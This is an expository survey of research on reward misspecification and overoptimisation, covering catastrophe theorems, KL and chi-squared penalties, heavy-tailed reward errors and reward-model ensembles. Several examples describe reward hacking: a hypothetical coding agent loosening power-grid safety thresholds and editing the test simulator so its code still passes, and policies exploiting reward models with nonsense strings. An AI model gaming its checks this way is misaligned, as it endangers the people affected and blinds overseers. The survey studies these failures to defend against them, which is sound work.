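The harms researchers have measured in users so far are mostly small or rare. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that drift becomes catastrophic once an AI system is capable enough. In their model, an agent that understands its environment and pursues a fixed proxy for human preferences will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. This is a theorem about a simplified world, so it applies to real systems only to the extent that they meet its conditions.

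### Leaving something out

The argument builds on a result from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which studied proxies that omit some of what people care about. In one of its examples, the designers of a recommender system care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

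The table follows such a system from an invented starting point, on the assumption that no quantity can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The final loss is small only because no quantity can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted quantity can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Their main condition is that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further gain in one quantity is worth less or requires giving up more of the others.

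Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a proxy can include every quantity that matters and still cause great damage if it weights them wrongly. For example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

### Scoring outcomes

Marklund's team asks how much information about people's preferences a proxy would need to contain to be safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The alternative is to judge the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a model to imitate people.

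In the model, each outcome o has a true reward r*(o) between −1 and 1, and a proxy reward. The agent knows the probability of each outcome under each policy, and it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Information here means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. The designer has to supply at least that many bits. A label recording which of two answers was preferred supplies at most one bit, so a million labels supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

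Two baselines define catastrophe:

- The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about people's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from competently pursuing an unrelated goal. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce those images.

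The second baseline can be far worse than the first because random behaviour usually leads to a few dull outcomes, while a capable agent can reach strange outcomes that nobody would reach by accident. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call anything below it catastrophic.

### The theorem

Let v be the safety threshold, and let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that pursuing an unrelated goal produces. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. If the agent's expected true reward is at least v, then

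information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ q)

where

D(v ‖ q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability v and the other with probability q. It does not measure how far a policy has moved from its reference policy.

The theorem has several conditions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. What people want is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable in the environment. The primordial value is not negative.

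Suppose v is 0.5 and q is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, and therefore at least 4 billion comparisons. Most of that requirement comes from the limit on attainability, since the minimum falls to 4,000 comparisons if that limit, p, is one in a thousand.

### Why the bits add up

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simplified case. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0, and only a small share q are safe. Each outcome is randomly assigned one of L labels. The environment makes only the outcomes with one particular label attainable, so the attainability of any outcome is 1/L.

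The designer chooses the proxy before anyone knows which label will occur. The agent later learns the label and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. A safe proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome highest for nearly every one of the L labels.

A proxy with no information about people's preferences would rank a safe outcome highest with probability q. Raising that probability to v takes at least D(v ‖ q) bits for one label. Because the rewards are independent, information about one label gives none about the others, so the total is at least L · D(v ‖ q) bits. Varying the success rate across labels can't lower this total, because D is convex in v and the average number of bits per label would be at least as high.

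### A coding agent on the power grid

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity company's software. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps running the grid as it does now. Random actions would also do little harm, since it takes some skill to write a code change that anyone would accept.

Now suppose a highly capable agent maximises a proxy that counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Both parts of the score look good, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has risen.

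The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They suggest that describing a single outcome, with all its future data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of safe outcomes.

The figure of terabytes is probably the weakest part of the estimate. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full, and that number depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits. Terabytes would be right only if safe outcomes were far, far rarer than that. They might be, since nearly all possible strings of data are gibberish, but the paper does not show that they are.

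The authors acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to assume that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Their second theorem groups outcomes that have the same true reward, so learning about one outcome reveals the reward of its whole group. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in the most attainable group. They argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

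That seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent could almost always reach some outcome in the group "the grid runs about as well as it does today", if only by doing nothing. For that group p is close to 1, and the minimum in the numerical example falls from 4 billion bits to about 4. The difficulty is then getting the agent to sort outcomes as people would, so that a grid with loosened thresholds does not count as running well. The theorem does not address this problem, because it assumes that the agent already knows the groups.

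### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of letting the agent maximise the proxy without limit, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. This has the same form as the usual objective in preference fine-tuning, with those policies as the reference. Under a strong penalty β, the change in expected true value is approximately

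covariance of proxy and true value across the starting policies / β

Suppose the proxy is k times the true reward plus independent noise. The average covariance is then k times the average variance of true value among the starting policies, which is positive as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others. So however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy at some level of optimisation pressure beats the contemporary value.

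The proxy in this proof contains only noise, with no systematic error. Noise alone can make answers worse here because the starting policies do much better than the average attainable outcome, and an agent that searches all attainable outcomes with a weak signal loses that advantage. In Gao and colleagues' account of Goodhart's law, noise alone could not make answers worse.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not its size. With very few bits, k has to be tiny, and the gain may be tiny too. The theorem also doesn't specify when to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Marklund and colleagues count KL penalties and early stopping as such limits, and point out that they also limit how much value a system can produce.

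### The revised definition

The March paper defines catastrophe partly by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. This is an awkward baseline because people disagree about whether such an agent would be disastrous. The same three researchers dropped it in a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), because its validity depended on non-obvious facts about the environment.

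The new definition again has two reference points. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make it definite, the authors choose the course of events whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

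V ≤ (1 − η) · baseline value + η · orthogonal value

At η = 1, the agent has wiped out the whole difference between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. The paper illustrates the need for degrees of catastrophe with a robot that knocks over a vase, which is worse than having no robot but hardly a catastrophe. The numbers in this table are invented, with the baseline value of a region's future set at 100 and the orthogonal value at 0.

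| Result of deploying the agent | Value | Highest η that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The grid runs slightly better | 101 | None |
| A robot breaks a vase | 99.9999 | 0.000001 |
| The grid fails for a day | 99.5 | 0.005 |
| The grid is ruined for years | 40 | 0.6 |
| Nothing people value remains | 0 | 1 |

A malicious agent could push the value below zero by seeking out what people hate. The paper deliberately excludes that case from its scale because the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it will cause harm as a by-product.

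The paper uses the computer game Minecraft to show why the orthogonal value is so low. Players build cities out of blocks in a three-dimensional grid. A very short program can fill the grid with random blocks or only air, but no program that short could describe a handsome park. A simple course of events, chosen without regard to what the players want, would therefore almost certainly contain no city. It would also be unlikely to contain a city they detest, such as one built entirely of giant spiders.

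The baseline includes future progress as well as past achievements. An exact calculation in a small grid world gives a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. About 4.1 of the difference comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would later make.

The March theorem still holds after the change. Under its conditions, any outcome selected without regard to people's preferences has the same expected reward, whether a capable agent or chance selects it. The two definitions therefore give the same lower reference point.

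However, V is an expected value, so the definition can miss a rare disaster. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of ruining the grid for years and otherwise makes it run slightly better. Its expected value is 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 101, or about 100.4. That is above the baseline, so deploying the agent would not count as catastrophic to any degree. Anyone applying the definition to a real system would need to consider the probability of very bad results as well as the average.

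### Chat models and single answers

Marklund and colleagues say their March results cover "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", including reward models fitted to human choices. But a chat model trained on single answers does not fit the conditions of those results well. Its reward model scores the answer, which is the model's own action, rather than what happens after somebody reads it.

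Treating the answer itself as the outcome would leave almost no room for a safety threshold between the two baselines, because a random network writes gibberish and an agent that maximised an unrelated score for single answers most likely would too. Attainability is also not a problem for any one prompt, because the model can write any answer. It becomes small only when the outcome includes the prompt, which the designer cannot foresee. The theorem then requires separate information for every prompt, whereas real reward models apply much of what they learn from one prompt to others.

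The reward model used to train a chat model gets only part of its information from preference labels. It starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people value.

Marklund and colleagues also concede in their conclusion that developers usually stop training early and then freeze a model's weights, so a deployed model is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were, and the authors ask for work on when frozen models are safe. The theorem therefore has little bearing on how today's chatbots harm their users. It applies more directly to agents that pursue a score over long periods and keep learning how to raise it.

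Even for such agents, a small error in the objective need not be catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned, but it need not sacrifice everything else for tea. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out safety for proxies that carry too little information about what people want. An objective that is right about everything except tea carries a vast amount of that information.

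Plenty of information does not guarantee safety, though. Cross and colleagues describe a railway agent that scores three of the four switch settings exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, any test that checks only whether a proxy is nearly always close to the true values will pass some catastrophic proxy. They stress that they show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

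### Changing the objective, or judging actions

The theorem assumes that the designer sets the objective and never revises it. In practice, companies do revise their objectives. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Marklund and colleagues see continual updating as a promising remedy. The designer can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and may learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They have not proved that this works, and they leave it to future research to find the conditions under which it would.

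Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did prove a result of this kind in their own model. At each check, the designer chooses as the proxy the quantities whose improvement currently adds the most value relative to the resources it uses. In the recommender example, the proxy starts as revenue and engagement. By the midway point, all four quantities are equally worth improving, so the designer stops the system with the true value at 20. The result requires a system that changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks, sacrifices the omitted quantities only to improve the others, and leaves the designer free to intervene. The grid agent would make intervention harder by altering the simulator, since the company relies on the simulator to notice that something is wrong.

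The theorem does not apply to an objective that scores actions. By definition, some uninformed policy achieves the contemporary value, so a designer could reward the agent for following that policy without supplying any information about preferences. The designer cannot give that instruction through an objective that scores only outcomes. But rewarding inaction is useless, and imitation mostly teaches an agent what people already know how to do. Marklund and colleagues point out that scoring outcomes is attractive mainly because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. People could instead judge each step the agent proposes, but they would have to recognise a good step towards a cure they don't understand, and Wen's experiments suggest that hurried judges can be misled about much simpler things.

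## Penalties on distance from the starting model, and when they fail

Developers add a KL penalty in the hope that a policy that stays close to its starting model will run into few of the reward model's large errors.

This hope has a mathematical basis under favourable conditions. The proxy reward of an answer is its true value V plus an error X, and the inequality behind the KL ceiling in Aouad and colleagues' data law applies to errors as well as to rewards. If X is normally distributed over the reference policy's answers with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL distance K can raise the average of X by at most σ√(2K). At 2 nats this limit is 2σ, so if the average proxy reward rises by 3σ, the average of V must have risen by at least σ.

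### Heavy and light tails

The ceiling depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas a normal distribution has a light tail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a heavy tail there is no ceiling at all. Name any average proxy reward and any KL distance above zero, and some policy earns that reward within that distance. Their construction copies the reference policy except in one respect: it gives answers with an error above some threshold t with probability c/t. Each of those answers contributes at least t to the average, so together they add at least about c. The KL distance is roughly

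(c/t) · log[(c/t) / old probability of exceeding t]

Suppose c = 10 and the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². At t = 10,000, the reference policy exceeds t in one answer in 100 million, and the new policy does so in one in 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the reference probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats, because the new policy would have to raise a probability of e^(−10,000) to 1 in 1,000.

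| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL distance if the old probability was 1/t² | KL distance if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence that the heavy-tailed exploit requires, bringing it arbitrarily close to zero. In the light-tailed case, other ways to gain 10 require somewhat less divergence, but they all need at least 7.6 nats.

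At t = 10,000 the new policy changes only one answer in 1,000, so its average true value hardly moves. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which sounds worse than what they prove. The policy is no better than its starting point, and the whole rise in proxy reward is an illusion, but on average it need not be noticeably worse. (The one answer in 1,000 could of course be a dangerous one.)

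When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the average true value keeps rising as the penalty weakens. The usual objective reweights each answer by exp((V + X)/β), where V is true value, X is error and β is the strength of the penalty. This weight splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The first factor always favours better answers, and the second doesn't change the distribution of true values because X is independent of V. If there is no limit to how good an answer can be, the average true value rises without limit. Error still accounts for some of the proxy gain, but never all of it.

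The same split appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, and let the threshold rise. With light-tailed, independent errors, the answers keep improving, which extends Gao and colleagues' result about noise. With heavy-tailed errors, and true values whose tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value falls back to its starting level, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a very large error than from a high true value.

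### From existence to training

The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the starting model, but not that training finds them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. With heavy tails, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the result depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL distance both grow, which might let true value grow too.

They are more worried about developers who cap the KL distance, or who keep adjusting the penalty to hold the distance near a target. Under a cap, a policy that already exploits the reward model can get more reward by making the exploit more extreme, and stay within the cap by moving its other answers back towards the reference policy. They support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

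### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Nobody can observe a reward model's errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined its scores instead, because light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were light-tailed.

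Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a technique developed to break chatbots' safeguards. The best string scored only 2.24, and the chat model's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that gave this string as 1% of its answers would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A policy at the same distance could instead give only answers that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary output.

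That is reassuring about these two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. But if reward models have light tails, we still need to explain why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Kwa and colleagues think the answer is that errors depend on true value. In their example, the true value V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is V plus an error. The error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But an excellent answer can score 10 only if it is ten standard deviations better than average, while a mediocre one can do so with an error of about four and a half standard deviations. Nearly all the highest scorers are therefore mediocre, and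 their average true value levels off at 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of rising without limit.

True value can fall when errors are largest on bad answers. The ceiling of σ√(2K) on the rise in average error still holds, since it does not require independence, but it is loose. At 6 nats, roughly the KL distance of best-of-1,000 sampling, it allows the average error to rise by 3.5σ, which could easily exceed the real improvement. Overoptimisation is therefore still possible with light tails, even though they rule out unlimited illusory gains at a small KL distance.

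Later evidence mostly agrees that rewards for ordinary answers are light-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that widely used open reward models often look this way on ordinary prompts, and the scores of their own small reward model were close to normal. They found heavier tails when they used a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, to attack a reward model. The policy passed raw token IDs to a Skywork reward model with a different vocabulary, and learned to produce strings that scored abnormally well but could be nonsense as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, while a second reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell.

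This differs slightly from the condition in Kwa's theorem, which concerns the reference policy's answers rather than those of a policy already trained to attack. But it shows that we can infer little about what a determined search will find from a well-behaved distribution on ordinary text.

### Chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty is lenient towards rare exploits because it counts the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become. Let w be that ratio, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). KL distance is the average of log w over the new policy's answers. The chi-squared divergence averages w itself:

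χ² = E_π[w] − 1 = E_ref[(w − 1)²]

In the example with t = 10,000, the exploit answers become 100,000 times more likely and make up one answer in 1,000. They add about 0.01 to the KL distance and 100 to χ². As t increases, their contribution to the KL distance approaches zero, but their contribution to χ² stays at 100.

There is a general guarantee behind this. The rise in average error equals the average of (w − 1)(X − mean of X) over the reference policy's answers, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that is at most

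σ√χ²

where σ is again the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. The errors may be heavy-tailed and may depend on true value in any way, as long as their variance is finite. A tail of 1/t² lies just outside that condition, and with a still heavier one, such as 1/t^1.5, exploits become cheap again.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a small change to DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They replace log w in the DPO loss with w + log w, where w is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. This penalises chi-squared and KL divergence together. They also clip very large margins. The best policy then raises an answer's probability roughly in proportion to its reward rather than exponentially. If rewards span a range R, no answer can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as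 it was under the starting model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, whereas a KL penalty alone allows about 22,000.

In Gans's three-answer example, replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty raises the peak expected true value from 0.862 to 0.878. More usefully, it gives the developer much more room for error in setting the penalty's strength. The KL penalty can be a little over four times weaker than its best setting before the policy becomes worse than the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty can be about fifty times weaker. The example favors the chi-squared penalty, because the bad answer C is the kind of rare, overrated answer that this penalty guards against.

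Huang and colleagues prove that their policy falls short of any other policy by at most a multiple of √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 plus the other policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy. With enough comparisons, their policy therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, including the reference policy, for which C is 1. DPO has no such guarantee, because its bound depends on the worst-covered policy it could have learned.

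The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared answers come from the reference policy, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The developer also has to choose β well, but the best value depends on C, which is unknown. The bound's leading factor grows as e^(2R). If the best answer beats the worst 95% of the time, R is about 3 and e^(2R) is about 400, so the bound is probably vacuous for a real language model with an ordinary dataset. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee if people's preferences do not come from a single score.

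They tested the method on the Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline.

| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

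At the standard setting of one pass with β at 0.05, the two methods are indistinguishable. Bad settings do far less damage to the new method, although it too declined over four passes at the higher β. It also moved the policy much less at the same β, so some of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty. Still, the finding fits Nguyen and colleagues' later test, in which a chi-squared penalty was the only older remedy that prevented DPO's decline.

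Zhang and colleagues compared the penalties in reinforcement learning. They made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of answers. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, a family whose second-order member is log(1 + χ²), it typically rose and levelled off. The same happened in the token attack. But they used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order two or more is never smaller than the KL distance, so the KL runs were again less tightly constrained.

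Caution has a price when the reward model is good. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, studied how to choose among sampled answers and found that a chi-squared rule can waste the samples by passing over outstanding ones. They estimate from the scores for each prompt how bold to be, and report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. (Their scores are bounded, so by a heavy tail they mean many answers near the top score, not a few enormous ones.)

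### Penalties on the situations an agent reaches

Both penalties so far compare what two policies would write in reply to the same prompt. When an agent acts many times in a row, small differences in each action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, and the trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy would. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

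They therefore penalise differences in occupancy, meaning how often the agent finds itself in each situation and takes each action there. Their guarantee starts from a modest assumption, that proxy and true reward have a correlation r above zero across the situations and actions of the starting policy. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward. A change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², by the same inequality as before, with χ² now measuring occupancy. So

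gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. To use the bound, the developer has to know r, which requires some measurements of the true reward, and the agent must not enter situations that the starting policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a lower bound.

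Occupancy is hard to compute, so a second network, trained to tell the two policies' situations apart, provides an estimate. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
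| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than it started. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. A KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well for glucose control (−48.9), so the choice of quantity to compare mattered more there than the choice of divergence.

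These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer usually can't do. For a chatbot that answers a single message, occupancy and action penalties are the same, so the only difference left in that row is between chi-squared and KL, and it is small compared with the variation between runs. The method is more promising for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but the experiments did not include any.

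### Bounded rewards

A simpler defence against heavy tails is to cap the reward. If every proxy reward lies in a range of width R, a policy at KL distance K from the starting model can change the average proxy reward by at most R√(K/2), however the errors are distributed. At 0.01 nats, this limit is about 7% of the range. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers training systems on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

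How much harm clipping does depends on whether the extreme rewards are real. A share-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for losing everything as for losing slightly more than the limit. Kwa and colleagues also warn against capping the average reward instead of each answer's reward. Once the average is near its cap, the policy gains almost nothing from further reward and does best by moving back toward the reference policy, which it can do if a few vastly overrated answers keep the average high.

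Capping the proxy reward does nothing about ordinary overoptimisation. Gans's three proxy rewards are bounded and close together, but the policy still collapses onto the worst answer.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, which suggests choosing a stopping point that theory shows is safe. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive such a point from geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

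A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow, and policies further in its direction earn more average reward. Suppose the true reward increases due east and the proxy arrow points 60° north of east. Each unit step along the proxy arrow then adds half a unit of true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to follow it. If the face runs 30° west of north, each step still adds half a unit of proxy reward but now subtracts half a unit of true reward, so the overoptimisation curve peaks where the path meets the face.

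The developer doesn't know where the true arrow points, but may know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy arrow. A step at angle φ to the proxy arrow is at most φ + θ away from the true one, so it cannot reduce the true reward while φ + θ is at most 90°. Such a step earns proxy reward at cos φ times the maximum rate. The rule is therefore to stop training as soon as the rate falls below sin θ times the maximum. In the example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is 0.87 of the maximum. The rate is 1 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the slide along the face, so training stops at the turn.

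Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grids, trees and random environments, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the proxies, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But the rule must allow for the worst true reward within the angle, and using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the four-fifths of experiments with no fall to prevent, stopping early could not help. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's θ is too small.

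The angle is also an awkward measure for language models because it gives every possible answer equal weight. In Gans's example, the proxy is closely correlated with true value across the reference policy's answers, but the angle between the two arrows is exactly 90° because of answer C, which the reference policy rarely gives. Moving the policy along the proxy arrow would add no true value, and the rule would forbid even the mild reweighting that improves the policy.

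## Scoring answers with several reward models

Reward model ensembles are meant to show where the reward model is accurate, which a penalty on distance from the starting model does not account for. A developer trains several reward models, usually on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. The models should give similar scores to answers like those in the comparisons. They should disagree on unfamiliar answers, because the comparisons don't determine those scores and each model's score depends partly on chance differences in training. The developer can then lower the reward for answers on which the models disagree.

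### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k. The usual rules are

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised score = mean − λ · variance

where the variance is the average of (r_i − mean)² and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is an invented example with two answers and three models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
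|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.48 | 2.42 |

The mean selects A, and the worst case selects B. The variance penalty selects A if λ is below about 0.27 and B if it is higher. Choosing B, the more cautious option, helps if the first two models overrate A, but it gives the user a worse answer if Model 3 underrates A.

The cautious rules also require the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry fit does not set. If both of Model 3's scores were 3 points higher, its preference would not change and the mean would still favour A by half a point, but the worst case would now favour A by 4 to 2. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Barla and colleagues, whose combined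 DPO policy takes the lowest of several implicit rewards, subtract an average from each reward for the same reason.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who reweights the models to make an answer's average score as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of the new weights from equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

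−β · log[average of e^(−r_i/β)]

This approaches the mean when β is large and the worst case when β is near zero. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, so loosening that penalty also moves the score closer to the worst case.

However, the variance approximation fails when β is small. At β = 0.1, λ is 5 and the approximation gives A a score of −7, although no model scored it below 1. The full formula gives 1.11. Five models also give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% even if the scores are normally distributed.

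### The 2023 experiment with noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to use ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate human raters, who often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons in different orders and from different starting weights in the final layer.

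In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score never declined with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline with simple averaging when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a weak penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times as strong, which removed a significant part of the improvement.

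The researchers also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty. This supports the idea behind ensembles, since a policy that optimises the mean can raise its score with answers that one or two models badly overrate.

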